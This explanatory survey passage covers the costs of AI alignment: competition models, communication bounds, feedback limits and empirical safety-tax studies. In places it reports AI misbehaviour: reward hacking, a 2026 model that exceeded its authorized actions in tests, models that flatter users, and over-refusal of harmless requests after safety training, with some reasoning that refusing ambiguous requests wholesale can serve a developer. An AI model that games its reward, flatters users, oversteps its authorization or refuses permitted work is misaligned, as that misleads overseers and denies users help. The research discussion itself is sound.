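In the comments, Christiano suggested that because people care less about the distant future, unaligned systems might gain a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that even a one-time advantage could cause people to lose much of what they value. He also saw a conflict between obeying people and competing well, because people make strategic mistakes, and an aligned system that goes along with them will do worse than a rival that plans only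 for its own goal.

Christiano answered that the system should not treat every idea its user has as an instruction. A user who says "start a car company" may be wrong about what is profitable. The user really wants to have more money and stay in control of it, and the system could choose a better way to achieve that. This reduces the conflict but requires the system to work out what the user would want on reflection. The user may not understand the resulting strategy well enough to check it.

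### How a small difference in growth adds up

The effect of an alignment tax depends on how often a system pays it. Suppose that an aligned system and an unaligned system start with equal resources. The unaligned system doubles its resources every period. The aligned system's growth rate is lower by a fraction $t$, because it spends some of its resources on alignment. After the unaligned system has doubled $n$ times, it has $2^n$ times its original resources and the aligned system has $2^{(1-t)n}$ times. The aligned system's share of the total is

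$$\frac{2^{(1-t)n}}{2^n + 2^{(1-t)n}} = \frac{1}{1+2^{tn}}.$$

| Cost of alignment | Aligned share after 10 doublings | Aligned share after 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate 1% lower | 48.3% | 41.4% |
| Growth rate 5% lower | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| Growth rate 10% lower | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth rate 20% lower | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% of initial resources, paid once | 47.4% | 47.4% |

A single loss of 10% leaves the aligned system with nearly half the total, but a growth rate that is always 10% lower leaves it with about 3% after 50 doublings. If its growth rate is 10% lower for only the first ten doublings and then matches its competitor's, its share stays at 33.3%. The same distinction matters in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano about efficiency. A system that is 95% as efficient ends up with 48.7% of the total if it loses 5% once, but with 15.0% after 50 doublings if its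 growth rate is always 5% lower.

A large initial lead delays this decline but doesn't stop it. If aligned systems start with 90% of the resources and their growth rate is 10% lower than their competitors', they fall behind after the competitors' resources have doubled about 32 times, and have 22% of the total after 50 doublings.

The example is simpler than any real competition. Fifty doublings multiply a system's resources by about a million billion, and physical limits might end growth much earlier. Even with a 10% lower growth rate, the aligned system grows about 35-trillion-fold in that time. Its smaller share is a serious problem only if the rival can use its greater resources against the aligned system, or if both need the same limited supply of something. The unaligned system may also be slowed by having to make sure that its successors share its goal, and only the difference between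 the two systems' slowdowns affects their shares.

### What two developers did in 2026

Competition can also affect how much developers are willing to spend on alignment. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

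A company that promises to pause whatever its rivals do could lose an unknown amount of growth. The revised policy limits this loss to situations where the company has enough of a lead to give some up, as one would expect from a developer that takes the effect of competition seriously. The revision is evidence of how Anthropic judged the loss from pausing alone, but it does not measure that loss. It also does not show that a model with its designer's objective would be less capable, because the pledge was about waiting for safeguards.

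In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Competition therefore does not always stop a developer from holding back a model, though one case is not enough to tell whether such delays are a one-time setback or will slow every later model. The model was held back because it was not aligned well enough, so this is not an example of an aligned model performing worse. Better alignment might also help a developer compete, because a model that goes beyond its instructions can be less useful to customers.

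## The cost of working out what an aligned agent should do

A system that serves people has to find out what they want, which takes computation and communication that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need because its goal is already specified. Most of the disadvantages in the earlier examples shrink when an agent gets more computing power. This one can remain even with unlimited computing power, because some of the information about what people want exists only in their heads.

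### Alignment as reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about $M$ objectives, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of up to $D$ possible states of the world. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about how likely the states are, and each can rule out some states that others cannot.

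The agents take turns announcing the score they expect. An announcement can help the others rule out more states, which changes the scores they expect. The agents have reached agreement when, for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]| \leq \varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta.$$

Here $f_j$ is the score, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure.

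For example, suppose an assistant and its user are discussing whether to delete an old file. There are four equally likely cases. Deleting the file is right in cases 1 and 4 (score 1) and wrong in cases 2 and 3 (score 0). The user can tell cases 1 and 2 from cases 3 and 4, while the assistant can only tell whether it is case 4. The true case is case 1.

The user starts by announcing 1/2. The assistant announces 1/3, which lets the user rule out case 4. The user then announces 1/2 again. In case 3, the user would now have announced 0, so the assistant rules out case 3 and its estimate rises to 1/2. They agree after three announcements, but neither can tell case 1 from case 2, so they still do not know whether to delete the file. Nayebi's definition requires the agents to agree, but their shared estimate can be wrong.

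The model builds on two older results. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with the same initial beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they all know each other's estimates. In 2005, Scott Aaronson proved an upper bound on the number of messages they need to reach approximate agreement. Nayebi allows the initial beliefs to differ and extends the analysis to many objectives.

### How much communication agreement takes

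Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and initial beliefs, every possible way of communicating takes at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it too. The size of the state space does not appear.

It does appear in a stronger bound for a narrower class of conversations. In these, the agents first bring their beliefs into line with a shared starting point, and no single bit can favour one state over another by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers such gradual updating realistic. For some objectives and beliefs, these conversations take at least on the order of

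$$M N^2\,[\,D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\,]$$

bits, where $\nu$ measures how much the agents would have to change their initial beliefs to share the same ones.

He also describes a procedure that always reaches agreement if the agents are rational and have unlimited computation. They pass their estimates around a network. As long as they disagree, some agent receives a surprising estimate within about $N$ messages and rules out at least one state. The $N$ agents can do this at most about $ND$ times between them, so this stage takes at most about $N^2D$ messages per objective. The agents then adopt a shared set of initial beliefs and continue until they agree. The total is at most on the order of

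$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The factor $M^3$ appears because there are $M$ conversations and each may use up only a share $\delta/M$ of the acceptable chance of failure. The messages needed grow with the square of $M/\delta$.

The formulas omit constant factors. The next table sets these to 1, so it shows how the bounds grow but not what a real system would need. It uses $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.5$.

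| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 3 | 100 |
| Agents | 2 | 10 |
| States | 100 | 1 billion |
| Minimum for any conversation | 40 bits | 33,000 bits |
| Minimum for gradual conversations | 640 bits | 5 trillion bits |
| Maximum for Nayebi's procedure | 35 million messages | 10<sup>17</sup> messages |

If people had to supply all the information at one bit per second, 33,000 bits would take about nine hours and 5 trillion bits would take about 158,000 years. So the number of states matters far more here than the number of objectives. A billion states is a small number, since 30 yes-or-no facts are enough to produce that many, and 300 produce about 10<sup>90</sup>.

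The lower and upper bounds are also very far apart. In the small case, the $N^7$ term accounts for almost all of the 35 million messages, so the bounds don't settle whether agreeing on three objectives is easy or very laborious.

### Hard problems for ideal agents

Nayebi argues that alignment can only be harder in practice than in his model, because his agents are perfectly rational, cooperate fully and receive every message. This follows only if the objectives and beliefs stay the same, and the model's lower bounds hold for objectives and beliefs chosen to make agreement difficult. Real people and AI systems reason less well, but their problem may be much easier. For example, two agents who start with the same estimates do not have to exchange anything. A language model trained on human writing probably shares many of its users' beliefs about everyday matters, so $\nu$ may be small there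 and larger in unfamiliar situations.

The same caution applies to Nayebi's conclusion that aligning a system with "all human values" is intractable. The bound for any conversation becomes enormous only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. With a separate objective for each of the billion states, the ten agents in the large case would need to exchange about 330 billion bits, which would take more than 10,000 years at one bit per second. But people rarely value each state separately. For example, a single objection to lying covers millions of situations. The theorem does not establish how many separate objectives human values amount to.

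The growth with $N^2$ also depends on requiring every pair to agree. Ten AI systems and one person form 55 pairs, but only ten of these include the person. If the AI systems do not need to agree with each other, the number of pairs that must agree grows in proportion to the number of systems.

### Agents that can only take samples

Nayebi then considers agents with limited computation. They can compute the score of a given state and draw random samples from another agent's initial beliefs, but they have no complete description of the scores or the beliefs. Their messages also contain random noise. To estimate what a message implies, an agent simulates many ways the conversation might have gone. If it simulates 100 possibilities for each message, three messages lead to a million branches and ten lead to 10<sup>20</sup>.

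The maximum time now grows exponentially with the number of states. Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective and shared initial beliefs. The agents' estimates may differ by half the scale, the procedure may fail half the time, and the agents must be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. The maximum number of sampling and scoring operations then has about 19 trillion digits, while the estimated number of atoms in the universe has 80. This upper limit is a weak guarantee for one procedure, and it does not show that two limited agents need anything like this long to agree.

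Rare states also impose a lower bound on sampling for limited agents. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, an agent that learns by random sampling needs around a million samples to notice the difference. Nayebi constructs a case with $D$ states where the difference is about $e^{-D}$, so the number of samples needed is at least on the order of $e^D$. This is about 485 million for 20 states and 10<sup>43</sup> for 100 states.

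The exponential growth comes from making the state so rare. If each of 100 states had a probability of 1%, a few hundred samples would usually be enough to see any particular one. The bound also applies only to agents that learn about each other by sampling, whereas a developer who already suspects a problem can ask about it directly.

Nayebi concludes from this result that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, is unavoidable somewhere in a large state space. He proves only that limited agents can miss a disagreement about a rare state. For harm to occur, the system must also reach that state. A system that behaves normally might never do so. But if the missed error makes the reward there too high, a system that searches for high rewards may go straight to it, even though random sampling would almost never find it. The worst case is therefore more relevant to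 powerful optimizers than the tiny probabilities suggest.

### When agreement is easier

Nayebi describes his results as a reason for "cautious optimism" because they also show what makes alignment easier. In a June 2026 talk, he advised developers to use few objectives and to choose ones that suit the setting or that nearly everyone accepts. A coding assistant, for example, needs to know what good code is but does not need an answer to every moral question.

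His main candidate for an objective that nearly everyone accepts is *corrigibility*. A corrigible agent accepts correction without resisting or manipulating people, ensures that any agents it creates do the same, and otherwise does its task. His design has five objectives in strict order of priority, with the task last. For one person and one AI system with a tolerance of 0.1, the bound for any conversation is only about 66 bits.

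A strict order of priority among objectives can cause a problem for an agent that relies on uncertain predictions. The agent will nearly always find some tiny difference between two actions on its highest priority, so it may never give the task any weight. The design is meant to avoid this by making the higher objectives simple checks on the agent's next action, which do not depend on predictions about the distant future. A corrigible agent's goal is also easier to specify, but people must later do much of the work of deciding what the agent should do, by correcting it.

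The 2025 version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* adds that agreement is feasible even in large state spaces if beliefs have a simple structure. To list the probability of every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts, an agent needs about a billion numbers. It needs only 30 if the facts are independent, and at most 120 if each fact depends directly on at most two earlier ones. Many everyday facts are related in such limited ways, which is a reason to think ordinary cases are much easier than the worst case.

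For the remaining states, Nayebi recommends checking those where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of covering all of them equally. He suggests using multi-round exchanges that search for failures. Developers would need to know roughly where the dangerous states are, which they may not know for a new kind of system.

### Feedback through a narrow channel

In Nayebi's model for unlimited agents, people know exactly what score they expect and can announce it. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a theoretical preprint by an independent researcher, assumes that they can't. It models a person as a communication channel with two stages. The person forms an internal judgement from what they really want, then turns that judgement into feedback, such as a rating. Each stage can lose information, and the stage that lets through less limits how much the AI system can learn.

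Suppose there are $K$ equally likely things that the person might want, and $C$ is the number of bits that the feedback can carry about which it is. Let $L$ be the smallest loss from serving the wrong one. Cao proves that the system's average loss is at least

$$L\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 K}\right)$$

or zero if this number is negative. The formula is an application of Fano's inequality, a standard result about how often a receiver must misidentify a message if it gets too little information. If every mistake costs 1, the loss is the error rate, and the formula gives the following minimum.

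| Information in the feedback | 1,024 possible wants | About a million possible wants |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 50% | 75% |
| 9 bits | 0% | 50% |
| 14 bits | 0% | 25% |

The formula does not include the number of training examples. More examples can teach a system to interpret feedback better, but they cannot restore information missing from the feedback in a new case. Cao suggests that a system trained beyond this point starts to learn the quirks of the channel instead, such as raters' liking for flattery. He notes that this is consistent with reports of models that flatter their users, though those reports could have other explanations.

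The main question is whether separate pieces of feedback can be combined. In the theorem, the system acts on one piece of feedback, and each case has its own target. If the same values lie behind many cases, a person can answer many questions about them. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each carrying one bit, can distinguish a million possibilities. Additional feedback about the same values would then lower the minimum error, unless the person's judgement always missed the same distinction. For example, a reviewer who cannot recognize a certain kind of software bug will keep approving programs that contain it, however many they review.

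The minimum can also be very low when nearly right answers are good enough. Suppose a person wants ten items in a particular order, and the loss is the share of the 45 pairs that the system puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, but two of them can differ in a single pair, so $L = 1/45$. With 4 bits of feedback, the formula gives a minimum loss of only about 1.7%. A smaller set of orders that differ more could give a higher minimum, but the result depends on which targets the analyst considers possible. To apply the theorem to a real system, developers would have to estimate both that set and the capacity of human judgement.

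### Whether "good" takes longer to describe than "capable"

Some writers on AI safety argue that making a mind good is harder than making it capable because goodness requires a longer description. They measure this length by *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million alternating ones and zeros, but the shortest program that prints a typical record of a million coin tosses is about as long as the record itself.

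In this view, capability has a short description, roughly "predict the results of every possible action and take the one that best achieves the goal". Human values contain many separate desires that often conflict, so their description is long. A process that selects descriptions at random is less likely to pick a long one.

The comparison is uneven because the short description of capability applies to an agent with unlimited computation. Capable agents on real machines need extensive knowledge and many shortcuts, and the argument's proponents accept that brains and large language models are extremely complicated. The description of a capable system may therefore be long too, and some of it will be about people if the system has to work with them.

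The main reply, from Carlsmith, is that a goal can point to a concept the system already has. If the system has a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them.

The pointer is short only because the system has already learned the concepts, so the total amount of information has not fallen. But developers train language models on trillions of words anyway, to make them capable. If the same text also teaches a model what people value, then most of the information requires no extra training, and the alignment tax includes only the resources needed to specify the pointer.

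The pointer may still be hard to get right. "What people value" and "what the raters approve of" are different concepts that usually lead to the same answer. If they differ in one case in a thousand, a training set needs about 700 random examples to have an even chance of including a case where they differ. In such a case, the raters approve of something that people do not value, so their feedback supports the wrong concept. More feedback of the same kind would make the problem worse. Developers would need better judgements of these cases, for example from raters with more time or expertise.

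The argument is about how hard it is to give a system the right goal. Once the system had that goal, a long description of it would not make the system worse at its work.

### Moral rules that save thought

Nayebi's procedure continues until everyone agrees, whatever the stakes. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should decide how much effort each decision deserves. They start from *contractualism*, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to in a fair negotiation. The ideal negotiation would take unlimited time and information, but a system with limited resources can approximate it, much as the resource-rational people in the planning experiments used subgoals to save effort.

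Levine and colleagues vary both how the parties reach an agreement and what they agree about.

| Subject of the agreement | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected meet and bargain | The system models each person and predicts what they would agree to | The system follows a similar earlier case |
| The weight of each person's welfare | A public health body decides how to share scarce resources | The system infers how much weight an action would seem to give each person | The system uses existing weights, such as equal weight for everyone |
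| A general rule | A legislature debates a law | The system imagines what would happen if everyone followed the rule | The system applies an existing rule |

Real negotiation over a single case is closest to the ideal but takes the most effort, while applying an existing rule takes the least. For example, a rule against giving out customers' addresses saves an assistant from weighing every request, but it gives the wrong answer when an ambulance crew needs to find a customer.

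To choose between methods, Levine and colleagues suggest maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ produces, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. They multiply the gains because an arrangement that leaves anyone with almost nothing then gets a low score. This product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

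Suppose an assistant divides computer time between two research teams. An equal split would give each team a gain of 4, while simulating a negotiation would find a schedule that gives each a gain of 5. Applying the equal-split rule costs 1, and simulating the negotiation costs 12.

| Stakes | Equal shares | Simulated negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 | 5 × 5 − 12 = 13 |
| Three times as high | 12 × 12 − 1 = 143 | 15 × 15 − 12 = 213 |

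The assistant should use the rule when the stakes are ordinary and simulate the negotiation when they are three times as high. But a weakness of the formula is that its answer depends on the units we choose. If we measure the teams' gains in units a third as large, the numbers triple and the assistant switches methods, although nothing has changed for the teams. Someone therefore has to decide how a unit of computation compares with a product of several people's gains, and the scale of that product changes with the number of people affected. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

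The assistant must also recognize when a case is unusual enough to need more thought. If it simulated a negotiation to find out whether it could rely on the rule, it would save no computation. Warning signs that take little computation to check, such as a large sum of money or a request unlike any earlier one, could help. They would miss some exceptions, for the same reason that random sampling misses rare states.

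An agent of this kind will sometimes choose a worse arrangement than ideal negotiation would produce, but it can still be a good agent for the machine it runs on. An agent that always tried to calculate the ideal agreement would be like the chess program that loses on time. The rules are proxies, but the agent can keep mutual benefit as its goal and set a rule aside when the stakes justify it. The proposal therefore differs from giving Sorg's bird a reward for neglected actions, because the bird could not check whether its reward still led to worms.

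Existing training methods differ in when this computation happens. Levine and colleagues liken ordinary training on human judgements to following precedents. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the results, so much of the extra computation happens before anyone uses the model. In Deliberative Alignment, a model reasons about written policies before it answers. Levine and colleagues cite evidence that this makes answers more helpful and less harmful, but the model must do the extra reasoning for every answer.

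They also tested their proposal on a language model, using rule-based thinking and simulated bargaining as the two strategies. Prompts could steer the model towards approaches that differed in computation and accuracy, and a simple prompt encouraged it to choose between them based on the effort and accuracy each case required. This is evidence that a model can adjust how much moral reasoning it does when asked to. To find out whether the people affected would accept the resulting decisions, researchers would have to ask them.

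## What alignment training costs language models

Alignment can cost a language model ability as well as computation. Developers measure this part of the alignment tax by testing the same model before and after alignment training:

$$\text{tax} = S(\theta_{\text{before}}) - S(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $S$ is its score on tests of general ability, such as mathematics or science questions. The number of weights stays the same, so size cannot explain the difference in score. A negative tax means the score went up.

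A positive tax does not prove that safe behaviour requires giving up ability, because the training may have done unnecessary damage. Comparing training methods helps show whether it did. If two methods make a model equally safe but one lowers its score by ten points less, safety did not require losing those ten points.

Askell and colleagues studied such losses in 2021 under the name "alignment tax". *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarizes the early findings. In 2022, training on human feedback made OpenAI's InstructGPT worse at some public language tests, but its developers greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates on the kind of text used for its original training. That year, Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse on general tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion.

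### A thousand examples of refusing

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that safety training makes such models worse at reasoning, and called the loss a "safety tax". They also built DirectRefusal, a set of about 1,000 training examples that pair harmful requests with brief reasoning and a refusal.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal and two similar data sets. They suspected that the wording of the examples harmed the model's reasoning. Other models had written most of the examples, so s1.1-7B was learning to reason in an unfamiliar way as well as to refuse.

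To address this, they have the model rewrite the examples before training on them. They ask it to restate each example's reasoning in its own words, then do the same with the answer. If the rewritten text exceeds 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or if the model comments on the instructions instead of following them, they keep the original. They then train the model in the usual way. The table shows the trained model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests and its average share of safe responses on three tests with harmful requests.

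| Training examples | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average reasoning accuracy by 39.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Rewriting the examples reduced the average loss to 9.1 points, though the model also became slightly less safe. The R1-ACT comparison is easier to interpret because rewriting doubled reasoning accuracy while average safety stayed the same. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from how the examples were written.

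Two further experiments support this explanation. As Xie and colleagues added more of the original examples, the model's answers to math problems became less like its earlier ones and less accurate. When they kept the number of examples at 600 and rewrote a growing share, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The numbers are noisy, however. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

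The smallest loss came from a method that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added weights. With rewritten examples, this method raised safety to 98.7% and left the reasoning average at 59.2%, slightly higher than before. This shows that the model could become much safer without losing accuracy on these tests. It does not show that rewriting was responsible, because training on the original examples with the same method left safety unchanged at 38.3% and so seems to have had almost no effect.

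Xie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that training a model on chains of reasoning can also severely reduce its safety. Losses in both directions could mean that safety and reasoning are fundamentally opposed, or that models forget whatever they are not practising. The success of rewriting makes forgetting the better explanation for most of the loss.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

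*Continual learning* is the study of how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from this field to safety training. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which the error would rise fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. A step that reduces errors on safety examples can increase errors on other tasks.

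The method removes the part of the step that affects the other tasks:

1. Take a small sample of general tasks, such as questions that test truthfulness, and calculate the gradient $g_r$ of the model's error on them.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_s$ of its error on the safety examples.
3. Subtract from $g_s$ the part that lies along $g_r$.
4. Change the weights using what remains, and recalculate $g_r$ every few steps.

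With one general gradient, the remaining safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Suppose a network has two weights, with $g_s = (1, -3)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$, and the step size is 0.01. An ordinary step changes the weights by −0.01 and +0.03, which reduces the safety error by 0.10 but increases the general error by 0.02. After the subtraction, the safety gradient is $(2, -2)$, so the weights change by −0.02 and +0.02. The general error then stays the same, but the safety error falls by 0.08, a fifth less than in the ordinary step.

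The calculation is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only the abilities the sample covers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to reduce one cause of the tax, and say the tax may have other causes.

They tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on examples of safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives each model's average score on six tests of general ability.

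| Model | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The tax fell from 5.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama, while average safety changed by less than a point. The effect varied by test. Qwen's score for following detailed instructions fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training but only to 64.0 with the subtraction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the subtraction made the loss larger, with a score of 70.6 compared with 72.1 after ordinary training. Both models had already gone through their developers' alignment training, so these figures cover only the additional safety training.

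The method takes more computation than ordinary training. In one comparison, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, training with the subtraction took 2 hours 56 minutes, and the older remedy of mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes. The method avoids part of the loss in ability by adding training time, which the developer spends only once.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar subtraction with training by reward. It changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the one for reasoning tasks, so it keeps any part of a step that helps reasoning. A separate language model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, nothing in the response is harmful, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer offers useful advice along with the refusal. The model being trained also practises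 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Sun, Liu and colleagues claim that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. The scores for the first three models below are averages of five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, while the largest model's score is from MMLU alone.

| Parameters | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | −1.45 |
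| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | −0.49 |
| 671 billion | 86.63 | 85.29 | 1.34 |

The differences for the smaller models could easily be due to chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer on it lowers the five-test average by 0.67 points, which is almost the entire drop for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The comparison may also understate the tax, because the safety training included practice in reasoning. If that practice alone would have raised a score by three points, an unchanged score would hide a three-point tax. A fairer test would compare each model with a copy that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training.

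### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its mathematical ability and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples from STAR-1 raised a model's average safety from 38.3% to 98.2%. The model could probably already recognize harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. But in a test of whether it also refused harmless requests, the share it answered fell from 100% to 30%.

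Poor data explains part of this. The ten examples that Xie and colleagues took from R1-ACT were all harmful requests, and the model trained on them answered 44% of the harmless requests in the test. The full data set also contains harmless requests, and a model trained on all 959 examples answered 81%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues had similar results with their 7-billion-parameter model. Before safety training, it refused 4.67% of harmless requests and responded safely to 51.7% of harmful ones. After safety training without harmless examples, it refused 47.67% of harmless requests. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduced this to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original rate, and the model responded safely to 96.1% of harmful requests.

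No training method can remove every such error if the model has only the text of a request. Suppose 100 people send the same question about a poison, and 95 are writing detective stories while 5 want to hurt someone. If the model answers a share $p$ of these requests, on average it helps $95p$ writers and $5p$ people who want to hurt someone. Better training cannot help it distinguish identical messages, though information about who is asking might.

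A developer may still prefer the model that refuses. If preventing one poisoning matters more to the developer than helping 19 writers, refusing all 100 best serves the developer's objective. The model then does worse at answering questions because of what its developer values, and no system with the same information and objective could avoid this loss.

### Predicting how people behave

Alignment training usually rewards responses that people approve of, which can make a model worse at predicting what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money. The researchers gave each model the history of a game and read off the probabilities it assigned to the person's possible next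 choices.

| Decisions | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models also predicted people's choices better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, before the players had any history with each other. In later rounds, people often take revenge for unfair offers or repay generous ones. When people make a single decision, their choices are closer to what game theory recommends, and so are the aligned models' predictions.

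The paper takes this pattern as evidence against general forgetting, which should have made the aligned models worse at everything. But forgetting could still be selective. Training on short exchanges might damage a model's ability to use a long history without making it worse at simple games.

The paper's preferred explanation is mathematical. A common form of alignment training maximizes a reward $r$ while penalizing departures from the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to response $x$, the best solution is

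$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people accept a certain offer 60% of the time and the base model predicts this correctly. If the training rewards accepting by 1 point more than rejecting and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of accepting is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to that of rejecting. The aligned model then predicts that 92% of people will accept.

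In this example, even with perfect training, the probabilities cannot both describe what people do and favour what is rewarded. This conflict arises only because the same probabilities serve both purposes. A model could in principle learn to use different probabilities for each, but the aligned models in the study had not done so. When the instructions asked for a prediction of what a person would do, base models still beat them in 105 of 108 comparisons.

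A researcher who wants to simulate voters can keep the base model, but then has to store a second model. The worse predictions may not matter to a company that only wants a helpful assistant.

### How the cost changes with size

Base models' advantage at predicting people grows with model size. In the bargaining games, base models' predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices than aligned models' predictions did, by 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 for models with at least 14 billion.

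Other losses vary with model size in different ways. Xie and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal. On the three reasoning tests given to both models, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 46.6 points with the original examples and the larger one lost 26.3. With rewritten examples, they lost 9.2 and 8.8 points, so the larger model no longer had a clear advantage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on safe answers. On four tests of general ability, these models lost an average of 2.1, 1.7 and 2.9 points, with no steady trend. Two or three sizes are too few to predict the losses of much larger models.

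Canale studies a related quantity, the *alignment burden*, which is the effort a training method needs to bring a particular fault below a fixed level. The paper models it as

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model. If the available computing budget grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent $\alpha$ below 1 means that correcting the fault takes a shrinking share of it. At exactly 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it grows. For example, with $\alpha = 1.2$, a model ten times as large needs about 16 times as much correction from a budget only ten times as large.

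Canale ran two *preregistered* studies, publishing the method and the rules for interpreting the results before analysing the data. One uses earlier experiments by Howe and colleagues on small models that classify text, such as spam filters. Attackers add text that causes mistakes, and developers train the model on such attacks until at most 10% succeed. In the other study, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to give fewer false answers, express fewer risky dispositions such as a desire for power, and agree less with the user's stated opinions.

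| Fault corrected | Exponent | 95% interval | Correction needed by a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on attacked text | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times as much |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3.0 times as much |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 6.8 times as much |

By the preregistered rules, the first three burdens grow more slowly than the budget. The result for agreeing with the user is undetermined. Its exponent was 0.89 in the planned runs, but the value in the table includes two runs Canale added afterwards.

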